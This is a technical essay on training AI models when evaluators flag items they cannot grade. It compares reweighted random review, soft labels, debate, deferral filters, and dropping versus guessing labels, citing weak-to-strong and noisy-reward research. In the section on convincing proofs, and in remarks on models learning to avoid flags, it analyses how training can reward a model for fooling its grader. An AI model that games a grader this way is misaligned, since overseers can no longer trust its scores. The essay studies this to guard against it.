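In reinforcement learning, random review also removes the incentive to avoid or attract flags. A dropped answer has the same effect as one that earns the baseline $b$. If experts review a flagged answer with probability 1/6, and the developer multiplies its push by 6, the average push is

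$$\tfrac{1}{6} \times 6 \times (r - b) = r - b$$

which is what the answer would have received if somebody had graded it every time. The baseline has to come from properly weighted rewards as well, and the review has to arrive while the answer is still typical of the model.

This weighting adds noise. By the approximation used earlier for weighted items, the 850 graded items give about as much precision as 526 equally weighted ones, and a single mistake by an expert counts six times. A developer could cut the weight to 3, but then the average push would be only half of $r - b$, as if the flagged answer's reward were halfway between its real reward and the baseline.

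### The selective labels problem

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the problem that random sampling avoids. Labels are selective when people's decisions determine which outcomes are observed, as in the bail and cardiac-arrest examples, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases. When an evaluator grades some training items and flags others, the graded items are likewise not a random sample of the training set.

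D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the problem at a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when an AI system would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but there were no such records when the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved.

D'Amour also explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that could help a developer who has no better experts to consult. Comparing two decision-makers with different habits reveals more than studying either alone, if cases are assigned to them at random. With flags, for example, one evaluator might keep 82% of items (77.9% with right answers and 4.1% with wrong ones), while a second keeps 80% (72% right and 8% wrong). If their grades are correct, at least 77.9% of all answers are right and at least 8% are wrong,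 so the model's accuracy lies between 77.9% and 92%. That range is 14 points wide, compared with 18 for the first evaluator alone and 20 for the second.

### Using what evaluators do know

An evaluator who cannot grade an item may still know something about it. De-Arteaga and colleagues' hotline study used call workers' decisions as labels wherever the workers almost always agreed. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) extends this to records in which only one expert saw each case. The method trains a model to predict the experts' decisions, then measures how strongly each expert's past decisions influence each prediction. If a prediction is confident and many experts influence it, the method treats it as a consensus and uses it as a label. Otherwise it uses the recorded outcome. On the hotline data, this significantly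 improved precision for high-risk cases whose danger the recorded outcomes did not capture.

To apply this to flags, a developer would have to ask evaluators for a best guess with each flag. The method also assumes that experts who agree are right. The researchers warn that experts may agree because they share a bias, and that the observed data alone cannot rule this out.

Where judges disagree, their disagreement can itself go into the label. If three of five judges think a proof is valid, the developer can train on a soft label of 0.6. For a soft label $q$ and a predicted probability $p$, the usual loss is

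$$-\big[q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\big]$$

It is lowest when $p = q$, so training moves the model's prediction toward 60%. If the developer had dropped the proof, the prediction would have depended on whatever the model learned elsewhere.

Combining several judgements helps when the judges make different mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, while a majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. Neither voting nor soft labels can correct an error that most judges share.

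### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions need knowledge from several fields, so no single specialist can answer them. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but still be sure that it isn't a heart condition. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, work out how to measure a model's accuracy using only judgements that rule out an answer.

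Their method applies to questions with $K$ possible answers, each belonging to one specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that field. A "no" rules out one option. A model that gives the right answer never picks the ruled-out option, while a model that gives a wrong answer still avoids it with probability $(K-2)/(K-1)$. If $q$ is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is

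$$A = (K-1)q - (K-2)$$

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time is right on 70% of the questions.

Each such label contains less information than a full answer, so the developer needs more of them. With $K$ options and accuracy $A$, matching the precision of $n$ ordinary labels takes $n\,(1 + (K-2)/A)$ of these labels. That is about 3.9 times as many for four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many for 16 options and 20% accuracy. Yin and colleagues worked in a setting close to the second case, using Japanese financial reports from 16 industries. Even with 15 "not this industry" labels for every ordinary one, their estimate had a standard deviation of 16.5 points, compared with 7.1 points for ordinary labels.

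The researchers also used these labels to improve AI systems. Two search programs proposed problem-solving workflows built from language models and kept the designs that scored well on the labels. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. But the search changed the workflows, not the models' weights, and the researchers made the specialists' answers from an existing answer key. The method also needs questions with a fixed list of options, which rules out most proofs and essays.

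### Helping the evaluator

A developer can also make a flagged item easier to judge by breaking it into parts that evaluators can handle, such as the separate steps of a proof. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to doing this for research tasks. Some of the parts will themselves need difficult judgement, and the results may be hard to combine. For example, ten papers that each suggest a model is safe look like strong evidence, but they may all rely on the same mistaken assumption, so an evaluator could judge every paper correctly and still be far too confident that the model is safe.

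AI tools can help too. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was 87.7% accurate, better than the human raters. It judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Sending those 280 to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

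Dropping the 280 sentences that were hardest for the AI would have left the developer with no labels for them, although assisted people could judge most of them correctly. Measured accuracy would have been higher, since the AI's accuracy on the other 1,638 works out at about 92.3%, a percentage point above the best combined result.

When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, with no clear overall gain. In a later round, when raters had more practice, showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate. Skilled raters had also labelled the sentences reliably, so the study did not test items that nobody can judge.

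Debate is a more ambitious form of help, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people, who judged statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a wrong general belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI that argued for one side did not help. Combining the judges' answers in a vote weighted by confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

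This is progress for the judges, but 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss, and a developer might reasonably hesitate to train on such grades. Keeping only the judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0% in a pooled sample, but left just 27.6% of the judgements, so the developer would again be excluding most items.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably. Of the five commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested without implanted beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Elasky and colleagues found a possible reason in experiments on code and logic puzzles, where one model proposed an answer and another criticised it. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked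 the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A developer could test for both conditions in advance, but comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's requires items with known answers.

### Keeping the system away from excluded tasks

A developer who cannot get grades for some tasks can limit the harm by not letting the system do those tasks. For example, if evaluators flagged a certain kind of proof and users never ask the system for one, its untrained behaviour on such proofs matters much less. The developer can put a filter in front of the model or train the model to hand such tasks back, using the flagged items as examples of what to refuse.

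Even when this works perfectly, it loses some correct answers. In the example, the model is right on 72 of the 180 excluded tasks, so refusing them all prevents 108 wrong answers but also gives up 72 right ones. A model that learns to hand tasks back may also do it too often, much as Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

The plan also depends on whether the system can recognise an excluded task when a user brings one. This is easier with task-level flags, since a filter for Korean prompts, for example, is simple to build. With output-level flags, the developer would have to run the evaluator on each answer before the user sees it. If the model has learned to avoid flags, that check will miss some of the answers it should flag.

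For hard tasks, the obvious signal for when to defer is the model's own confidence, but its quality varies by subject. Saketos and colleagues had small Qwen models answer each question 20 times and measured how often the answers agreed. On two sets of mathematics problems, more agreement meant higher accuracy. On medical exam questions, agreement was nearly useless as a signal because accuracy barely changed until all 20 answers matched. Even then, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A deferral rule that treated these scores as accurate had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best rule that learned from expert reviews.

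Before relying on a filter, a developer can test it on new tasks by asking evaluators which ones they would flag and comparing their answers with the filter's decisions. In an invented example, two filters are tested on 1,000 requests, 180 of them for excluded kinds of task, and both wrongly refuse 5% of the other 820.

| Share of excluded tasks caught | Excluded tasks answered | All tasks answered | Excluded share of answers |
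|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 797 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 90 | 869 | 10.4% |

With no filter, the share would be 18%. The developer has to repeat the test as users bring new kinds of task. Refusing tasks also creates selective labels, because nobody finds out whether the system has become good at tasks it never attempts. Letting it try a random few of them under expert review would show when the developer can relax the restriction.

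### The alternatives side by side

The table assumes that each alternative's requirement is met. If a requirement isn't met, most of the costs of dropping items return, and the developer may also add wrong grades.

| Alternative | Skew toward easy tasks | Ungraded conduct | Incentive to avoid or seek flags | Failures missing from scores | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral of every flagged item | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | Enough competent experts, in time |
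| Random review with weights | Removed on average | Reduced | Removed on average | Reduced to a margin of error | Competent experts for a sample |
| Partial labels | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Informative judgements without a shared bias |
| Assisted evaluation | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Help that works on the flagged items |
| Restricted use | Remains | Matters less | Remains | Matters less | A boundary the system can recognise |

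## When is a missing label worse than a wrong one?

Even with some expert help, many flagged items in a large training run will never get a competent grade. The developer can either drop these items or tell the evaluator to grade them anyway and train on the guesses. In the 1,000-task example, the guesses would be right on 55% of the 140 flagged hard tasks. Whether the guesses are worth training on depends on both how many are wrong and how the mistakes arise.

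### Random mistakes

Suppose an evaluator is equally likely to misjudge any answer, whatever the answer looks like. Let $\theta$ be the true share of good answers and $q$ the chance that a grade is right. The share of answers that pass is

$$\theta q + (1-\theta)(1-q) = (1-q) + (2q-1)\,\theta$$

If label accuracy $q$ is 0.55, a rise of ten points in $\theta$ raises the pass rate by only one point. The signal is multiplied by $2q-1$, but when passes and failures are about equally likely, the noise is about the same as with perfect grades. Because noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, $n$ labels of accuracy $q$ carry about as much information as $n(2q-1)^2$ clean ones.

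| Accuracy of the guesses | Value of one guess, in clean labels | Value of all 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 5.6 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 22.4 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 50.4 |

The formula overstates the value of noisy labels when most answers are good or most are bad. For example, if 95% of answers are good, a label with 80% accuracy is worth about a tenth of a clean one.

The 140 guesses, worth 1.4 clean labels, help only if training gives them little weight. The 60 unflagged hard tasks have grades that are 75% accurate, so they are worth 15 clean labels. Adding the guesses at a fifth of the weight of the other grades raises the total to 16.4. Adding them at full weight gives 200 grades with an average accuracy of 61%, worth only 9.7 clean labels, so the developer would have done better to drop them. At full weight, the guesses start to help once their accuracy passes about 59%.

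Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a related threshold for reinforcement learning. They describe a grader by $J$, the share of good answers it passes minus the share of bad answers it passes. If it is equally accurate on both, $J = 2q-1$. In their model of GRPO, the probability $p$ of a bad answer changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Bad answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. As long as $J$ stays positive, noise slows learning without changing where it ends. With a $J$ of 0.1 and even odds, learning starts a tenth as fast as with a perfect grader. Rad and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was above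 zero and fell when it was below.

### Mistakes that follow what looks convincing

Now suppose an evaluator who cannot follow a hard proof passes it if it looks convincing. Here are 100 invented proofs.

| | Looks convincing | Does not look convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 30 | 20 |
| Flawed | 25 | 25 |

The evaluator labels 30 valid proofs and 25 flawed ones correctly, so the accuracy is again 55%. But these labels are much worse than equally accurate labels with random errors, because the simple rule "pass what looks convincing" predicts all 100 of them, while "pass what is valid" predicts only 55.

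With two labels, there is a 30% chance that both agree with validity, in which case the right rule would still fit the data. With ten labels, the chance that all of them agree is about 0.25%. Adding labels here only increases the model's confidence in the wrong rule, whereas it would average out random mistakes.

In reinforcement learning, the damage may not show at first. If training only moves probability toward the convincing proofs, the pass rate climbs from 55% to 100% and the share of valid proofs rises from 50% to 54.5%. Then the model gets better at making proofs look convincing. A valid proof may need an awkward step that puts the evaluator off, while a flawed proof can leave it out. Once 90% of flawed proofs look convincing but only 80% of valid ones do, $J$ is −0.1 and further training makes flawed proofs more common, which the pass rate doesn't reveal.

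*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support for the distinction. Within its framework, training on biased labels does not converge on the true answer, and mixing them with a second biased source generally doesn't fix this. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the structure of the mistakes mattered a great deal, as well as their number. They conjecture that if two models are equally capable, the one that imitates the labels better will generalise worse.

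### Wrong labels on hard tasks or clean labels on easy ones

Early results gave some reason to use weak labels. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on language tasks with labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, though results were much poorer for reward modelling. By contrast, training on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles brought no improvement on the hardest ones.

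He, Yin and Peng (2024), in *Guiding Through Complexity*, compared training on hard problems with training on easier subtasks. They took difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions and had GPT-4o-mini split each into two or three easier subtasks. They then replaced a chosen share of the solutions with ones that reached a wrong answer, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on either the full problems or the subtasks. The model trained on full problems with 90% wrong answers scored about 11 points higher on MATH than the one trained on subtasks with 10% wrong answers.

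The wrong solutions contained a lot of correct mathematics, so this result is weaker evidence against exclusion than it looks. In a sample of GPT-4o-mini's wrong solutions, only 11.7% of the steps were faulty, compared with 40.0% for Command R, another language model. About nine in ten final answers were wrong in both training sets, but a model trained on GPT-4o-mini's solutions scored 44.8% on MATH, while one trained on Command R's scored 32.8%. A pass or fail from an evaluator who cannot judge a proof contains no correct steps to learn from, so the result applies mainly to evaluators who write out solutions.

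He and colleagues also trained on full problems and subtasks together. In all seven combinations they tested, adding the subtasks raised the average score over five benchmarks by 0.6 to 2.4 points. A developer who can grade parts of a flagged task therefore has useful data to add, even if the grades on the whole task are poor.

Wrong labels did more harm in reinforcement learning. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,769 mathematics problems whose answer keys were all wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of test problems, was 9% lower than with correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting the final answer in a box. Given several attempts at each problem, it also solved fewer than the untrained model did.

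The wrong keys were the same base model's earlier mistakes, and Zhu and Kang attribute the loss to a loop in which the model earns reward for repeating them. This resembles the example of the convincing proofs, because the labels follow a pattern the model can easily reproduce.

Training on random integers as answer keys did even worse, leaving accuracy 6.7% to 27.8% below the untrained model's, so dropping every problem would have been better. These labels differ from the random mistakes above because a random integer hardly ever equals the right answer. The grader rejects nearly every correct solution and rewards only chance matches with a wrong number, so $J$ is probably zero or slightly negative.

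Accuracy fell less when fewer answer keys were wrong, by 1.5% with 10% of them wrong and by a little over 3% with half wrong. Methods that correct rewards by assuming random noise did not help, because the mistakes were specific to particular questions. The researchers also corrected human mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that training on the uncorrected version lowered accuracy by 5% to 12% across five models.

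### Filtering weak labels

Burns and colleagues compared training on all of a weak model's labels with training on only the 5% to 20% about which it was most confident. Using the smaller set helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate and stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. This is consistent with the random-error calculation, in which poor guesses do harm at full weight and better ones are worth keeping.

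In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) built a better filter by training a small network to predict, from a weak model's internal activations, whether that model's label was right. They then trained stronger models on the labels the network rated most likely to be right. The table gives one example from each of their three areas.

| Task and student model | No training | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
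|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo 2 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The chess filter favoured easier puzzles. To measure the effect of this alone, the researchers drew unfiltered labels with the same mix of difficulty as the trusted ones. The easier mix raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 22.1% to 24.8% but lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's from 38.1% to 35.9%. For the larger student, the trusted labels more than made up for the loss.

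This is the strongest experimental case for exclusion here, but every method in the comparison trained on the same number of examples. The comparison shows that a trusted label is better than a doubtful one, but not that having no label is better. A developer who drops flagged items usually has fewer left to train on. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues set a threshold to keep the error rate below 10%, only 16.1% of the pool remained. Training the filter also requires correct labels from similar tasks.

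Replacing doubtful labels can work too. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained a classifier to predict which questions a strong model could already answer. They used the strong model's own answers for those questions and adjusted the weak labels for the rest. On science questions, with a weak model that was 64.7% accurate, this gave 83.3% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for using every weak label unchanged and 93.4% for using correct labels.

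A search by AI agents suggests that how training uses labels may matter more than whether it keeps or drops them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model on a weak model's preference labels. The researchers had tried using all the labels and using only the confident ones, and their own best attempt recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents' best method recovered 97%. Among their other methods, one discarded half the data and recovered 75%, one trained on the confident half before moving on to all the data and recovered 68%, and one kept everything but softened the least learnable labels and recovered 62%.

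However, the agents could check their ideas against the correct answers as often as they liked, and nobody has those answers for items that no evaluator can judge. When the researchers tried one of the top methods at production scale, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why filtering might help. A weak model labels items correctly when they contain an easy clue. Some of those items also contain harder information, which a strong model can learn from the correct labels. Items with only the hard information are more likely to have wrong labels, and long training on them can make the strong model forget what it learned. On this account, the most useful items to keep are those that an evaluator can judge from an easy clue and that also teach something hard.

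### The three premises again

The case for exclusion assumes that evaluators can recognise what they cannot judge. The best defence of this assumption is that they often can. The trust network for general knowledge ranked a correct label above a wrong one 92% of the time, and the one for mathematics did so about 84% of the time. The strongest objection is that evaluators are least likely to flag their systematic mistakes. Someone persuaded by an invalid proof feels no doubt, so the mistake stays in training. The trust networks also became less reliable on a different kind of task, and developers most need flags when the tasks are new.

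The second premise was that an excluded item puts no false signal into training. This is true of task-level flags, and Zhu and Kang's random integers show how much damage a false signal can do. It is false for output-level flags, because dropping an answer has the same effect as giving it the baseline reward. But that reward is often a smaller error than a confident wrong grade. If the baseline is 0.5, a flawed proof that the developer drops gets half a point too much, while one that the evaluator wrongly passes gets a full point too much.

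The third premise, that a missing signal does little harm, depends on what would otherwise fill the gap. Dropping the 140 hard tasks loses the equivalent of 1.4 clean labels if the alternative is near-random guesses at 55% accuracy, but 140 if the alternative is expert grades. The premise is therefore a good reason to drop tasks rather than guess at their labels, but a poor reason to avoid paying for expert reviews.

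Supporters can add that a model may learn the missing skills elsewhere. Ansh suggests training on fields that are just as hard but easier to check, such as the design of secure cryptographic protocols, and relying on transfer between fields rather than from easy tasks to hard ones. This would avoid the weak point of many easy-to-hard results, though Ansh offers it as an intuition, without experiments.

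The best objection is that transfer can introduce systematic errors even when every training label is correct. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use either easy labelled data or no labels. The task was to tell right from wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. On a mixture of mathematics and political value judgements, the methods were about as confident about the value judgements, which have no correct answer, as about the mathematics. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the true labels.

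### Gaps can be counted, but people forget them

A developer can return to the 180 flagged items when a better evaluator becomes available, but would have to check all 1,000 items to find the 101 mistakes in a fully graded set.

A wrong label can go unnoticed for a long time, as happened in the mathematics data that Zhu and Kang examined. At least 16% of the answers in a supposedly wrong set were right. Earlier researchers hadn't noticed this when they found that models learned well from the set, and they took the result as evidence that reinforcement learning tolerates bad labels. To find the right answers, Zhu and Kang needed a stronger model to list every valid answer, a symbolic checker, a second model as judge and repeated manual inspection.

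Bowkis and colleagues point out that later work usually exposes mistakes of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give up the idea. But correcting a mistake requires a result that contradicts it. On safety questions, that result might be a harmful act by a system already in use, so a developer may have only one chance to get the grade right.

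The advantage of a known gap lasts only as long as someone remembers it. Once the developer removes the flagged items from the dataset, the next team receives 820 graded tasks with few errors and no sign that most of the hard tasks are missing. The gap is then as hard to notice as a wrong grade. The developer can easily prevent this by keeping flagged items in the file with an empty grade and a reason for the flag. For output-level flags, the file also needs to include the answer, since a later model may never write it again.

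### When to drop and when to grade

| | Favours dropping | Favours grading anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's mistakes on flagged items | Follow a pattern that the model can learn | Are mostly random, with grades clearly better than chance |
| Transfer from the kept items | Strong | Weak |
| Use on the excluded tasks | Rare, or blocked by a reliable filter | Common |

These conditions can conflict. If the mistakes are random and transfer is strong, it hardly matters whether the developer grades the items or drops them, as long as poor guesses get little weight. If the mistakes are systematic, transfer is weak and users often bring the excluded tasks, both options are bad. Grading those tasks would teach the model to look convincing on them, and dropping them would leave its behavior on them to chance. The developer then needs expert grades or a way to keep the system from doing those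 tasks.

The accuracy of the guesses matters most when the mistakes are random. If the guesses are 80% accurate, dropping all 140 would reduce the value of the hard-task grades from about 65 clean labels to 15. Thirty expert grades would usually be enough to distinguish 80% accuracy from 55%, but not 55% from 59%, the accuracy at which guesses begin to help if they are given full weight.

A second evaluator can help show whether the mistakes have a pattern. Two evaluators who are each right 55% of the time, and whose mistakes are random and independent, would agree on 50.5% of the items. If both pass whatever looks convincing, they would agree on all of them. So if experts find that the guesses are poor but the evaluators still agree, the developer should drop the guesses.
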